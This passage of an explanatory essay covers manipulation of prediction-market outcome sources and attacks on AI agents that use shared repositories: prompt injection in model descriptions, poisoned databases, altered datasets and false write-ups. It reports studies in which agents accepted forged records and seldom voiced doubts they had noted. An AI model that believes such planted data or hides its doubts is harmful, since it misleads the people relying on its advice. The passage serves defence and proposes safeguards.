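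In the spring, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 1% of ordinary windows, but a third of those in which a burst went against it. These figures alone don't prove manipulation, because a large purchase prompted by real news would also help the underdog. The timing is better evidence, because the bursts began when the contract did, came at its closing times and were largest when a small push could decide the bet, and news does not arrive on that schedule. The buyers are also unlikely to have been sellers of the contract hedging against a loss, since the value of a bet that is 90% decided barely responds to the Bitcoin price and leaves them almost nothing to hedge.

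The study labels 821 of the 243,155 accounts as manipulators. Each had traded in at least five of the suspect windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Over eight weeks, they made a combined $8.2 million in those windows before fees, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. In all other windows, the 821 accounts roughly broke even.

These sums are less certain than the existence of the bursts. The researchers picked the accounts because they had made money in the suspect windows, and a group of lucky traders picked the same way would also show large profits there and little elsewhere. The choice of the top tenth of windows is also a convention, so it may include some windows without manipulation and miss others with it.

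The contract settled on a price from Chainlink, which takes medians of averages from many exchanges, including Binance. The medians don't always protect against someone who trades on one exchange, because other traders profit from any gap between exchanges and so keep their prices within a few hundredths of a percent of each other. Someone who moves the price on the largest exchange can therefore move the combined price past the contract's threshold.

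#### Why the fifteen-minute contract was safer

Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract settled on the same price feed, but the extra buying or selling in its last ten seconds was only about 7%, and no reversal followed. According to the study, the price has longer to move away from its starting point, so fewer windows end close enough for a push to change the result. Too little money at stake does not explain the small effect, because the contract was the most heavily traded of its type at the time.

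A rough calculation suggests that this is only part of the explanation. If the price wanders at random, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time. Over a window three times as long, the price would typically end √3, or about 1.7, times as far from the start, so a push of a given size would decide the outcome about 42% less often. But the measured burst shrank by about 86%. The fifteen-minute figures come from October 2025 to February 2026, before the shorter contract opened, when perhaps fewer traders had thought of the trick.

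Averaging worked better still. On 7 August 2026 Polymarket stopped using the price at a single instant, and from 14 August it used the average over the last 60 seconds. A push that lasts ten seconds now moves the result a sixth as much. In the 79 days that followed, the extra burst in near-even windows disappeared, and a burst no longer helped the underdog. The researchers also followed 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in suspect windows during the 79 days before the switch. Only 323 were still trading, and their profit in such windows was $8,000. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because some of the earlier profit came from luck, but luck can't explain why the bursts stopped. The study found little sign that manipulators had spread their trades over the whole minute instead.

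### Who rules on what happened

Some questions can't be settled by a measurement such as a temperature or a price. Polymarket sends many disputed outcomes to UMA, a system in which owners of a digital token vote on what happened. Those who own more tokens get more votes. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose some of their tokens. Small holders therefore do best by voting the way they expect large holders to vote, even if that answer is wrong.

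By March 2025, traders on Polymarket had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. UMA's voters ruled that it had, although the two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its clarification of the question but refused refunds. Critics alleged that one holder had cast about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the vote, through three accounts to avoid losing a bet, but the voting record can't confirm that motive.

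An organisation's information may be used to settle bets even if it never offered it for that purpose. The Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, publishes a map of the fighting in Ukraine, which Polymarket used to settle bets on whether Russian forces would take particular towns. On the night of 15 November 2025, somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. Bets on the town's capture paid out, and the edit was gone by morning. The institute confirmed that the edit was unauthorised. Because of the timing, observers suspected that the editor had bet on the outcome, but this remains an allegation. A cruder method is to put pressure on the source. Insurance Journal reports that an Israeli journalist said Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem.

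The price of enough tokens to win a token-weighted vote overstates the cost of an attack, because the attacker can sell the tokens afterwards. If a winning share costs $3 million and later sells for $2.8 million, the attack costs $200,000 and is profitable whenever the attacker gains more than that from the ruling. If a repository lets its members vote on outcomes and one person can open many accounts, an attack is even cheaper.

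### Choices for a repository

Using several sources is the most direct protection against a false measurement. If the repository scores flood models on the median of three gauges, an attacker has to falsify two. The gauges should have different owners and data connections, and stand far enough apart that one person can't reach two in an evening. As the Bitcoin case shows, changing one source must also not change the others. Extra gauges cost money to install and maintain. Their readings also differ without any tampering, since a river is not equally high everywhere, so the repository has to decide beforehand how large a gap should prompt an inquiry.

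Averaging readings over a longer period makes a brief deception less useful. The Paris contracts depended on the day's highest reading, which a few minutes of heat can change. The spike on 15 April raised that figure from 18.8°C to 21.9°C. If the temperature fell as quickly as it rose, the same spike would have raised the day's average by only about 0.04°C. When the outcome is a market price, such as the price of wheat, a closing auction that pools many traders' orders can give similar protection. Nasdaq's yes-or-no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index use such an auction for settlement.

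But averaging also hides short real events. A half-hour flash flood barely changes a daily average, yet it may be what the town most needs to predict. The averaging window should be longer than an attacker can keep up the deception, but shorter than the event. For some floods no such window exists, and the repository has to rely on its other defences.

Delayed scoring gives people time to notice a problem. One day would have been enough to catch the edit to the war map, and two weeks might have been enough in Paris. But the delay also slows honest newcomers. The contributor who needed 95 daily forecasts to earn full influence would need about 215 if every score arrived 30 days late, because each forecast carries only the influence its author had on the day of submission. The same delay would let a dishonest contributor submit bad forecasts for a month before losing any influence, unless the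 repository divides the account's influence among its unscored forecasts.

The repository can also limit how much anyone gains from a single reading. It could cap the prize, spread a contributor's score over many rivers and dates, or stop using all-or-nothing thresholds. Suppose forecasts are scored on whether the river passes 4.5 metres, and it reaches 4.49. A false reading two centimetres higher would give full marks to a forecast that should have got none. If the repository scores the predicted water level, the same two centimetres hardly matter. But the council cares about the threshold, because that is where the water comes over the bank. Smaller prizes also attract less expertise. And the repository controls only its own rewards, so others can still sell insurance or open a betting market on the same gauge.

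An appeal procedure is the last resort when a reading or a ruling looks wrong. The repository could let anyone submit evidence within two weeks of an outcome, and have a panel with no stake in the outcome publish a decision with reasons. Appeals take the panel's time, and people who lose money will appeal even when the result is correct. The panel also becomes a target for the kind of pressure the Israeli journalist described.

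If successful appeals usually cancel the question, a forecaster who expects a bad score could escape it by tampering with the gauge clumsily enough to be noticed. A better rule is to name a second source in advance and use it whenever the first fails, cancelling the question only if both are unusable.

### When one source trains a model and then scores it

None of these choices helps much if the record was already false before the model was built. Suppose a developer who wants to sell houses beside the river also maintains the gauge, and has set it to read 20% low for years. When the river peaks at 5 metres, the gauge records 4. A model trained on the gauge's history predicts 4 metres and gets a perfect score. A second model, which uses rainfall and the shape of the valley, predicts 4.9 metres, and the repository records an error of 0.9 metres. Testing on held-back data, delaying the score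 or averaging the readings would not correct this, because all the readings come from the same gauge.

Reports from the people who run a project have the same weakness, and Gaia's prototype Fangorn partly relied on such reports. A tree-planting project might report a survival rate of 90% each year when the true figure is 60%. A model trained on the old reports would forecast 90%, the next report would match the forecast, and investors would see a model with an excellent record.

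Random site visits can break this circle. Suppose the false figure brings the project $50,000 a year. If an inspector finds the dead trees, the project loses that money and another $150,000 in future sales. Cheating loses money on average once the chance of a visit exceeds 25%. If a visit costs $4,000, inspecting a quarter of the projects costs an average of $1,000 per project a year. The inspectors should choose the sites after the reports are in, and the projects should have no say in who inspects them. For a small community project whose credits bring in only a few thousand dollars, even $1,000 a year may be too much.

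The repository should also state beside each score who controls the outcome source, and whether the same source supplied the model's training data. If so, the repository needs to check the outcomes at least occasionally against a different source. For the flood model, that could be satellite images of flooded land or insurance claims by street. A satellite may pass over a day after the peak, and claims leave out uninsured houses, so neither is precise enough to choose between two good models. Either could still reveal a flood that a gauge missed because it was reading a metre low.

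## Letting AI agents use shared models and data

Suppose the river gauge is accurate and the repository holds both the hydrologist's flood model and the landowner's altered copy. The council asks its agent whether to build the wall. The agent searches the repository, picks a model and bases its advice on the yearly chance of a flood that the model gives. Its arithmetic is correct either way, but it recommends building the wall if the model gives 2% and not building it if the model gives 1%.

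The false 1% can enter in several places. The search may rank the landowner's copy first. Someone with access to the repository's database may have changed the number in the hydrologist's own record. Or the software that connects the agent to the repository may return a number that isn't in the record. Reviewing the agent's reasoning won't expose the error in any of these cases, because the reasoning is sound.

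The landowner could instead hide an instruction in the model's description, telling any AI agent that reads it to advise against flood walls. This attack, called prompt injection, works because agents don't reliably separate data from instructions, as *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Developers can scan for text that contains commands, and restrict what an agent may do after reading a stranger's text. Neither measure catches a false number, because it contains no commands and the agent using it is still doing what the council asked. An injected instruction also typically affects a single interaction, while a false record can mislead the agent in every later session that retrieves it.

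### Agents that believed a poisoned database

*Oracle Poisoning* tested what happens when someone changes the records themselves. Its researchers corrupted a working codebase database with about 42 million entries. Agents reach it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data.

In the main attack, researchers added three records describing a chain of functions that receives a user's request, cleans it and passes it to a database. The cleaning function, which would have protected against SQL injection (an intruder typing database commands into an ordinary form), did not exist. Before the records were added, an agent answered that it could not confirm any cleaning took place. Afterwards, it concluded that the risk appeared to be under control. When a separate list of the programmers' tasks did not mention the function, the agent dismissed the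 omission, reasoning that "not all code changes are tracked in work items".

The team then compared nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 30 trials each, using a tool that always returned the same false records. A repeat with a live poisoned database gave matching results. When asked directly whether the code was protected, the models accepted the false claim in all 269 trials that finished. That count includes six answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 that added caveats. Excluding them lowers that model's rate to 80% and leaves the other eight at 100%. The nine models also accepted a second false claim, about the newest version of a software package, in all 270 trials.

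The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked three of the models to analyse the code's security in general, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. Some of that drop comes from the models giving hedged answers when the question didn't require a yes or no, so it doesn't mean they detected the forgery. A council can ask open questions first, but it eventually needs a yes or no about the wall.

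Agents did judge whether a record looked plausible. None of the three models tested accepted false records with suspicious names. They accepted false records with reasonable names and a small slip, such as the wrong file type, 15% to 32% of the time, and correctly named ones 100% of the time. The models also mostly refused to recommend obviously unsafe code, whatever the database contained. An agent might therefore reject a flood model that gives a 90% chance of flooding every year, but a change from 2% to 1% would look normal.

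GPT-5.1 rejected the false records every time when the researchers pasted them into its prompt, and accepted them every time when they arrived through a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for calculations. Six models adopted wrong results 40% of the time when a code-running tool returned them, but only 2% when the user supplied the same output. The paper found no such gap for web searches. Anyone testing an agent before letting it use a repository should therefore test it through the real connection.

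The attack in *Oracle Poisoning* requires write access. In the system it studied, the agents' tools shared a login that could read and change the database, so any authenticated user could plant a record. An open repository lets strangers publish new models but should not let them overwrite the hydrologist's. The 100% figure therefore measures how often agents believe a competent forgery once they have read it. An outsider would first have to get the agent to choose the forgery.

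### Warnings and second opinions

The same researchers tried several defences that leave the database unchanged. Telling the agents to verify every tool response independently, or to treat all outside data as possibly compromised, had no measurable effect. The agents acknowledged the instruction in their reasoning and then accepted the false records.

Challenging an agent after its answer worked much better when the challenge was specific. Three models changed their assessment in 97% to 100% of trials when asked whether an attacker might have inserted that particular cleaning function. But a defender who already knows which record to ask about needs little help from the agent. When asked only whether any of the data might be unreliable, the models cast doubt on true records exactly as often as on false ones.

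Yang and colleagues found that instructions can make models slightly less likely to accept false tool results. They altered what tools returned to 14 models, which adopted plausible false search results 68% of the time. The models switched to the false answer 56% of the time even on questions they could answer correctly without searching. In six of these models, an instruction to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption from 75% to 70% for searches and from 40% to 30% for calculations. Labeling search results "low reliability" had about the same effect. Stronger models did better, but in a smaller test, four models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 still adopted roughly half of the false search results.

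Agents often don't report their doubts. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4% of the final answers that contained a false result included a warning about it. Yet two models whose full reasoning the researchers could read had noted a conflict in about nine out of ten of the calculations they got wrong this way, and had usually mentioned the correct value too. The absence of a warning therefore doesn't show a council that the agent found nothing odd. The agent's reasoning, if the council can read it, is a better place to check for doubts.

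Giving models a second source to check worked far better than any warning. *Oracle Poisoning* gave three models another tool that searched the actual source code, where the cleaning function was missing. The share of trials in which they simply trusted the database fell from 100% to zero for two models and to 25% for the third. Most often, the models pointed out the contradiction and recommended an investigation. However, the experiment included only ten trials per model, and the source code contradicted the database outright, which real sources seldom do.

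In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) found that whether an agent recovered from a corrupted result depended largely on whether it then received clean data. They asked an agent 24 questions about public data tables and corrupted the first result it received. The agent answered correctly in all 48 runs when a second attempt could reach clean data, and in 47 of 48 when it reviewed its first answer against clean data. With either method, it was wrong every time the second result was also corrupted. In a larger set of experiments, there were 101 runs in which an agent checked a false result and adopted it anyway. In 78 of them, every relevant check had also returned corrupted data.

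### Altered copies of public datasets

An outsider's attack works only if the agent finds and chooses the poisoned data, and *Distributed Denial of Science* included this search in its experiment. The researchers took public datasets on five subjects, such as traffic stops in Philadelphia and the safety of driverless cars, and made altered copies with misleading descriptions. For example, the genuine Philadelphia data ended in 2018, so they invented figures up to 2024. To avoid misleading anyone else, they put the copies in private repositories that looked public to the agents. They then gave three research agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary research questions that did not mention any dataset.

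The agents downloaded the altered copy in 84% of 450 runs. It affected their findings without any caveat in 49.6% of runs. They flagged a problem with it in only 6%, usually as a mistake in the methods rather than as tampering. Gemini was misled most often, in 62% of its runs, and the GPT agent least often, in 31%. Attacks that made a real effect seem absent worked about as well as attacks that exaggerated it. Having the genuine dataset as well didn't always help, because some agents believed the false description and criticised the genuine data instead. One agent stated that the altered dataset came from a pre-registered study, although nothing in the description indicated this.

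Asking for a more critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%, partly because agents downloaded the altered copy less often. Among runs that did download it, the share still fell from roughly 68% to 35%, so the critical prompt also helped after the search. Agents more often set the data aside for reasons other than suspected tampering, for example because it seemed unsuited to the method the prompt asked for. The prompt did not reliably make them better at recognising tampering.

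The researchers next tested two defences, in another 450 runs divided between an unprotected baseline and the two defences. Describing the agent to itself as a rigorous and honest scientist still left 17% of runs misled without a caveat. The second defence added an audit of every dataset, with five checks:

- whether credible publications use it
- whether its downloads and endorsements suggest that people trust it
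- whether its numbers contain statistical anomalies
- whether related datasets agree with it
- whether someone may have manipulated it to distort results

With the audit, no run ended in an unqualified false finding. In 9% of runs, the altered data still had some influence, but the agent qualified the finding. In 2% of runs, the audit produced a recommendation against using a genuine dataset. Disagreement with related datasets best predicted a high-risk rating from the agent, followed by statistical anomalies.

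The zero is encouraging, but the attackers had not adapted to the audit. Anyone who can run fifty accounts can inflate downloads, and a careful forger can avoid anomalies in the numbers. The comparison with related datasets is harder to defeat, but it only works if such datasets exist, and the landowner's river may have only one gauge.

### Claims that an agent cannot check

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, asked why agents reject some false claims and adopt others. They studied agents that look for software weaknesses and consult a library of public write-ups by security specialists. They wrote false write-ups for 11 training challenges and 11 real vulnerabilities. A false write-up might lead an agent to dismiss a real weakness as harmless or to look for one that didn't exist.

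Park and colleagues sort the claims by what an agent could use to refute them. The flood model has examples of each kind:

| How the agent could refute the claim | Flood example | What agents did in the study |
|---|---|---|
| From the files in front of it | "The average of these fifty readings is 3 metres" | Rejected it |
| From its general knowledge | "A flood wall prevents all flood damage, however high the river rises" | Newer models rejected more of these than older ones |
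| Only from facts it can't observe | "Someone moved the gauge in 1998, so the earlier readings are too high" | Adopted it |

Claude Opus 4.6 rejected false claims about three well-known vulnerabilities. It adopted all seven false claims that concerned recent vulnerabilities and depended on facts outside the files. It rejected an eighth claim about a recent vulnerability, which had fooled an earlier Claude model, because it knew enough about the software. In tests on the training challenges with no competing source, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted the false claim in all 23 runs.

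The researchers grouped some claims partly by how the agents had responded to them, so the match between the groups and the results is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still true that a stronger model can refute more claims because it knows more, but it cannot tell by reasoning alone whether someone moved a gauge in 1998.

On five challenges, adoption fell from 100% to zero or nearly zero when the agent was told to separate claims it could verify from claims it couldn't. In *Oracle Poisoning*, by contrast, warnings did nothing. The difference is probably that these agents had the program's source code to fall back on, and that the instruction gave them a definite task instead of general advice to be careful. Retrieving several write-ups also helped, but only when an accurate one existed. A write-up took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, so an attacker could publish several that agree with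 each other.

### World models that are wrong without anyone altering them

Poisoned weights can mislead an agent that previews its actions in a world model, but *False Prophets* shows that an adversary may not need them. It's enough to steer the agent towards an action whose result the unpoisoned model predicts wrongly.

The study tested two world models, Qwen-AgentWorld and Meta's Code World Model, which predict what a computer will display after a command. The researchers had another AI model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven likely weaknesses. They ran each script on a real machine and counted a prediction as wrong unless it matched the output exactly.

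| What made the script hard to predict | Qwen-AgentWorld wrong | Code World Model wrong | Could better training fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the outside world, such as the state of a network | 95% | 89% | No |
| Chance, or the order in which parallel tasks finish | 69% | 91% | No |
| Details of the installed software version | 59% | 91% | Not fully |
| Long or endless computation | 52% | 69% | Not in general |
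| Very long output | 75% | 84% | In principle |
| Misleading names or structure | 9% | 69% | In principle |
| Instructions hidden in the script | 4% | 45% | In principle |

Training can't remove some of these errors because the answer isn't available to learn. A model can't reliably predict whether a particular machine has a certain network connection unless it is given that information. If the result depends on chance, a single prediction will often be wrong however good the model is. Predicting running time also has a mathematical limit, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it will ever finish. Both models underestimated running times in 95% of cases.

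Many of the mistakes would be harmless, such as a wrong guess at a random number. The bias towards success is more worrying, because an agent that uses a preview to avoid damage needs it most when something goes wrong. Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted the exit code, which indicates whether a script succeeded, for 97% of the scripts that ran normally, but for only 4 of the 13 that ended in an error and about half of those that ran out of time or memory.

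A flood simulator also can't account for facts nobody has given it. If a contractor blocked a drainage channel this morning, a model trained last year will still predict that opening a sluice gate upstream is safe. *False Prophets* recommends supplying current facts about the environment, running the prediction several times, and limiting the time and money an action can use, but it didn't test these measures. Its researchers knew of no publicly available agent system that relied on such world models yet, so there is still time to avoid making the prediction the only safeguard.

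### A procedure for the council's agent

These experiments suggest an order of work for an agent that takes advice from an open repository:

1. The council gives the agent permission to read the repository but not to change it.
2. The agent loads only the version that a reviewer approved, using the hash and signature in its version record.
3. It obtains a second estimate that comes from different data, collected by different people.
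4. It calculates the flip point from the council's own figures.
5. If the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the flip point, it makes no recommendation and reports both.
6. Before any step that the council can't undo, such as signing a building contract, it asks a person.

For the $12 million wall, each percentage point of yearly flood risk is worth 0.01 × $40 million × 0.7 × 30 = $8.4 million over thirty years. The flip point is therefore 12 / 8.4, or about 1.4% a year. If the hydrologist's model gives 2% and satellite records of past floods suggest 3%, both are above the flip point, so the advice is the same and the agent can go ahead. If the satellite records suggest 1%, the wall is worth building under one estimate but not the other, and the agent should stop. Two sources will nearly always differ, and this check keeps the agent from giving up whenever they do.

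| Step | What it costs | What the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Agents can't send results back directly | It blocks changes made through the agent's own connection by design, but not false uploads |
| Pinned version | The agent misses corrections until someone approves them | Hash checks are reliable, but none of these studies tried them as a defence for agents |
| Second source | Time, and often money; a small river may not have one | Tested by *Oracle Poisoning* on three models and by Tao and Yin |
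| Flip point | A few more runs of the model | Routine in government appraisals, untested against poisoned data |
| Abstention | Delay | Untested in these studies |
| Human approval | Staff time | Recommended by Park and colleagues, untested |

Read-only access conflicts with plans such as Gaia, in which agents also send revised estimates back to the network. A repository can still accept these estimates if it holds them in a queue until they are checked, before other agents can read them. Consulting the second source probably adds the most time. In Tao and Yin's experiments, an extra round of work raised the average time per question from about 17 seconds to between 34 and 40. That delay hardly matters for a decision about a flood wall, but it would matter for an agent that controls a sluice gate during a storm.

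If the agent abstains when sources conflict and the council builds nothing in the meantime, the landowner can prevent construction just by publishing a false 1% model. The agent should stop only for a source that meets the same standard as the one it already uses, so that a model from a day-old account can't block a decision. The council also needs to name someone to resolve the conflict and set a date for doing so.

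Human approval can fail too. *Oracle Poisoning* didn't compare agents with people, and a human analyst might well have believed the same forged records. A request for approval should therefore show the source of the flood estimate, the flip point and any conflict the agent found, because someone who sees only "The wall is not worth building. Approve?" has nothing to check. Requests should also be rare, because a person who must approve fifty small steps a day will probably stop reading the requests.

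### When many agents make the same mistake

Suppose 200 towns each ask an agent about a flood wall, and each agent has a 5% chance of relying on a false model. On average, ten towns get bad advice. If the towns use 200 unrelated models, the number will usually be close to ten, and the chance of more than twenty is about one in a thousand. If they all use the same model, the average is still ten, but the failures are correlated, so either no town gets bad advice or all 200 do.

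Two hundred mistakes at once do more harm than the same number spread over many years, because towns that would normally lend each other pumps and crews all need them in the same week. A shared mistake is also harder to notice, since a council that compares its estimate with its neighbours' will find that they agree and may take this as confirmation.

The attacker's work does not grow with the number of victims. One changed record in the *Oracle Poisoning* database would mislead every developer whose agent asked about it, and one false write-up can reach every security agent that retrieves it. *Distributed Denial of Science* also warns that once scientists have published findings based on an altered dataset, later agents may take those findings as independent evidence that the dataset is sound.

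A second source offers much less protection if it shares a component with the first. If two models each have a 5% chance of being false, for unrelated reasons, both will be false 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Now suppose both import the same rainfall estimate, which is false 2% of the time, and the rest of each model is false 3% of the time. Each model alone is about as reliable as before, but both are now false about 2.1% of the time, more than eight times as often. The risk is even higher if an attacker can read the list of imports, because they will target the shared estimate. As in pooling, the agent should count models with the same parent as one source.

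Using different AI models helps in some cases. The nine models in *Oracle Poisoning* all accepted the same well-made forgery, so a town would have gained nothing by switching between them. But in *Distributed Denial of Science*, the three agents agreed on which runs to flag hardly more often than they would have by chance. Treating a run as suspicious if any agent flagged it raised detection by 41 percentage points for agents with the scientist description and by 19 points for those that also ran the audit. This rule also triples the computation needed and will produce more false alarms.

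A repository can limit how many towns a false change reaches at once by releasing new versions in stages. If ten of the 200 towns receive a new rainfall estimate two weeks before the rest, someone can question it while the other 190 towns' agents are still using the old one. The delay also applies to corrections, so if the old estimate is the false one, those 190 towns will use it for another two weeks. None of these studies tested staged releases.

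## Finding and reversing corruption: lessons from Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap

Releasing a new rainfall estimate to ten towns first helps only if somebody notices within two weeks that it is wrong. The best evidence on how long people take to notice errors comes from Wikipedia. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that anyone can edit, also show what happens to the copies people have already taken.

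### How Wikipedia catches a bad edit

Wikipedia guards against bad edits in several ways. Filters check each edit against a list of rules and can block it before it appears. Programs called bots undo obvious vandalism. Volunteers called patrollers check new articles and recent changes. Any editor can add a page to a watchlist to see later changes to it. Administrators can protect a troubled page so that only experienced editors can change it.

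Undoing an edit on Wikipedia takes almost no work because the site keeps every version of a page, but knowing which edits to undo is hard. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from the history of French Wikipedia, describes a revert as erasing other contributors' work in a single click. It identifies a revert when the hash of a page matches that of one of the previous 15 versions.

Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, receives about ten edits a second, too many for people to check them all. Search engines and voice assistants also use its data. In 2017 a vandal changed Bulgaria's national anthem in Wikidata to the pop song "Despacito", and iPhones gave that answer to anyone who asked. Patrollers now use a program that scores each edit by how likely it is to be vandalism, so they can review the most suspicious edits first. In *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates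 and colleagues (2025) tested a better program. With it, patrollers would have to review 29% of edits to see 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% with the existing program.

The new Wikidata program considers both what an edit changes and who made it. A version that ignored who made the edit did about as well as one that relied almost entirely on that information. This matters because a filter that flags edits mainly because newcomers made them drives newcomers away. A model repository could similarly rank changes by how much they alter a model's output, regardless of who submitted them. But the Wikidata program was trained to recognize vandalism from edits that people had reverted, so it may miss the kinds that people overlook.

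### Minutes for most errors, years for a few

*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) found that, among newcomers' article edits that other editors undid within 48 hours, the median time to reversal was 105 minutes. Including slower corrections would raise the median.

Bots are much of the reason vandalism on Wikipedia is reverted quickly. ClueBot NG, one of the busiest anti-vandalism bots on English Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013) found in *When the Levee Breaks* that the time to revert an edit almost doubled during the breakdowns. People did eventually undo the edits the bot had missed, so its main effect was to make reverts faster.

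Some falsehoods on Wikipedia last for years. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) examines 21,218 hoax articles, which describe people, places or events that never existed. Editors flagged 90% of them within an hour of the first patrol, 92% within a day and 96% within a month, but 1% lasted over a year. A hoax that survived its first day had an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. An article on the "Bicholim conflict", an invented war, held Wikipedia's "good article" award for about five years. These figures leave out hoaxes that nobody has found, so the real share of long-lived ones must be higher.

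The successful hoaxes looked credible, and on average they were nearly twice as long as genuine articles. When Kumar and colleagues showed people a hoax beside a genuine article and didn't let them look anything up, people picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program got 86% of the same pairs right, but it could also use the creator's editing history and check whether other articles had mentioned the subject before the article existed. *Hoaxpedia* (2024) found that hoaxes went through few revisions between their creation and their deletion. Similarly, a flood model may go unedited for three years because it is sound or because nobody has read it.

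A false flood estimate is even harder to spot than a hoax because it looks like any other estimate. The closest case that has been measured is probably the citation of retracted scientific papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 such citations and found that 71.6% needed correcting. Those citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years, although the retractions were public.

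Editors corrected a citation sooner if a program called RetractionBot had flagged it, and later if other scientists had cited the paper often. Shi and colleagues can't show that either factor caused the difference. Still, the delay for often-cited papers is worrying for a repository, where a component that hundreds of models import may look too well established to question.

### How many wrong decisions a delay causes

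A repository can convert a detection time into a number of bad decisions:

wrong decisions = queries per day × share near a flip point × share of those flipped × days

Suppose a flood model receives 2,000 queries a day, 1% of them from towns near their flip point, and a false estimate flips the decision for every one of those queries. That causes 20 wrong decisions a day, or 60 if the corruption lasts three days and 600 if it lasts thirty.

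Now suppose a hundred models are corrupted in turn, each receives the same 2,000 queries a day, and the corruption lasts as long as the hoaxes did.

| Time until someone flags it | Models out of 100 | Wrong decisions from all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Up to an hour | 90 | Up to 75 |
| An hour to a day | 2 | 2 to 40 |
| A day to a week | 2 | 40 to 280 |
| A week to a month | 2 | 280 to 1,200 |
| A month to a year | 3 | 1,800 to 21,900 |
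| More than a year | 1 | At least 7,300 |

The four slowest cases cause at least 85% of the wrong decisions. Making agents wait a day before loading any new version would let reviewers catch 92 of the hundred cases before they did harm, but those 92 cause at most 115 of the more than 9,000 wrong decisions. An operator with a few spare hours a week would therefore do better to re-examine old components that many models import than to make the patrol of new ones a few minutes faster.

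Assuming equal traffic is a simplification. Kumar and colleagues found that longer-lasting hoaxes got somewhat fewer views per day, though more in total.

### When the administrators are the problem

Patrols and reverts protect a page only if the people with the most power over it want it to be accurate. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) describes how a small group of administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia from at least 2011 to 2020 and filled it with far-right bias and disinformation. Croatia's fascist regime ran a concentration camp at Jasenovac during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac called it a "collection and labor camp", while the English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp.

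In 2021, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published an outside expert's assessment that called the affair "project capture". The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* quotes the assessment's conclusion that the group apparently consisted of "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies". Editors had been complaining since about 2007, according to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper.

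Reversal tools fail in this situation because they work equally well for either side. If an editor corrected the description of Jasenovac, an administrator could revert the correction, protect the page and block the editor. The accurate version stayed in the page history, where anyone could read it. An append-only log would have had the same limitation, because it can prove what changed but can't remove an administrator who keeps reverting corrections.

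The complaints went to a discussion page for all of Wikipedia's language editions, and the 2021 assessment described the "evident failure" of that process. Volunteers eventually removed many of the administrators, and the wider community banned their leader from every edition in November 2020. The assessment warned that the group might return under new accounts. It recommended that Croatian Wikipedia choose its administrators jointly with the other editions in the region, whose languages its readers can understand, and explore merging with them.

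Serbian Wikipedia is similar to Croatian Wikipedia in age and size and faced similar threats, but it largely escaped capture. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed members of both communities and suggest that three conditions together made capture possible on the Croatian site: it was a valuable target, it was slow to give newcomers authority, and it relied on personal relationships instead of formal rules. Two cases can't establish the cause, but a young repository run by three volunteers who are friends could easily meet the last two conditions.

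Such a repository needs someone outside the group who can overrule it. It could have an appeals panel that the operators don't appoint, and let another institution hold a complete copy of the models and their history so that contributors could start again elsewhere if the operators turned hostile. But splitting a community can also make capture easier. According to the assessment, the capture happened partly because one language community was divided into several small Wikipedias, which let editors sort themselves by political opinion and left fewer people to disagree with them.

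### Corrections that don't reach the copies

On 10 August 2018 an OpenStreetMap user replaced the name of New York City with an antisemitic slur. Other volunteers quickly undid the edit and blocked the user, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). Twenty days later, the slur appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and New York's bike-share app, which all used maps from Mapbox, a company that draws partly on OpenStreetMap. A member of OpenStreetMap's data working group told TechSpot (2018) that the slur came from an old copy of the data.

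Mapbox's software flagged the edit and held it for a person to check, but the reviewer approved it by mistake, according to *Zero tolerance for hate speech* (Gundersen), the company's account of the incident. The label was live for four hours. Mapbox fixed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it, so about three hours had passed before the report. Phones that saved the map while the label was live could go on showing the slur for longer.

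Mapbox was reviewing about 70,000 changes a day and blocking about 50 acts of vandalism, or one in 1,400 changes. A reviewer who approves nearly everything may stop reading closely. Mapbox concluded that one person's mistake should not have been enough to let the edit through, and planned a second review. It could also have checked the edit against the current version of OpenStreetMap before release, which would have shown that volunteers had rejected the edit weeks earlier.

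A copy of a corrupted model can do as much damage as the original. Suppose another site copies the flood model while it is corrupted, answers 200 queries a day and updates once a month. The repository corrects its own version after three days and 60 wrong decisions, but the copy causes another 60 over thirty days. An agent that loads one approved version by its hash can also keep using a corrupted version after the repository corrects it, so it should check a list of withdrawn versions each time it loads a model.

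### Planting material for editors and chatbots to find

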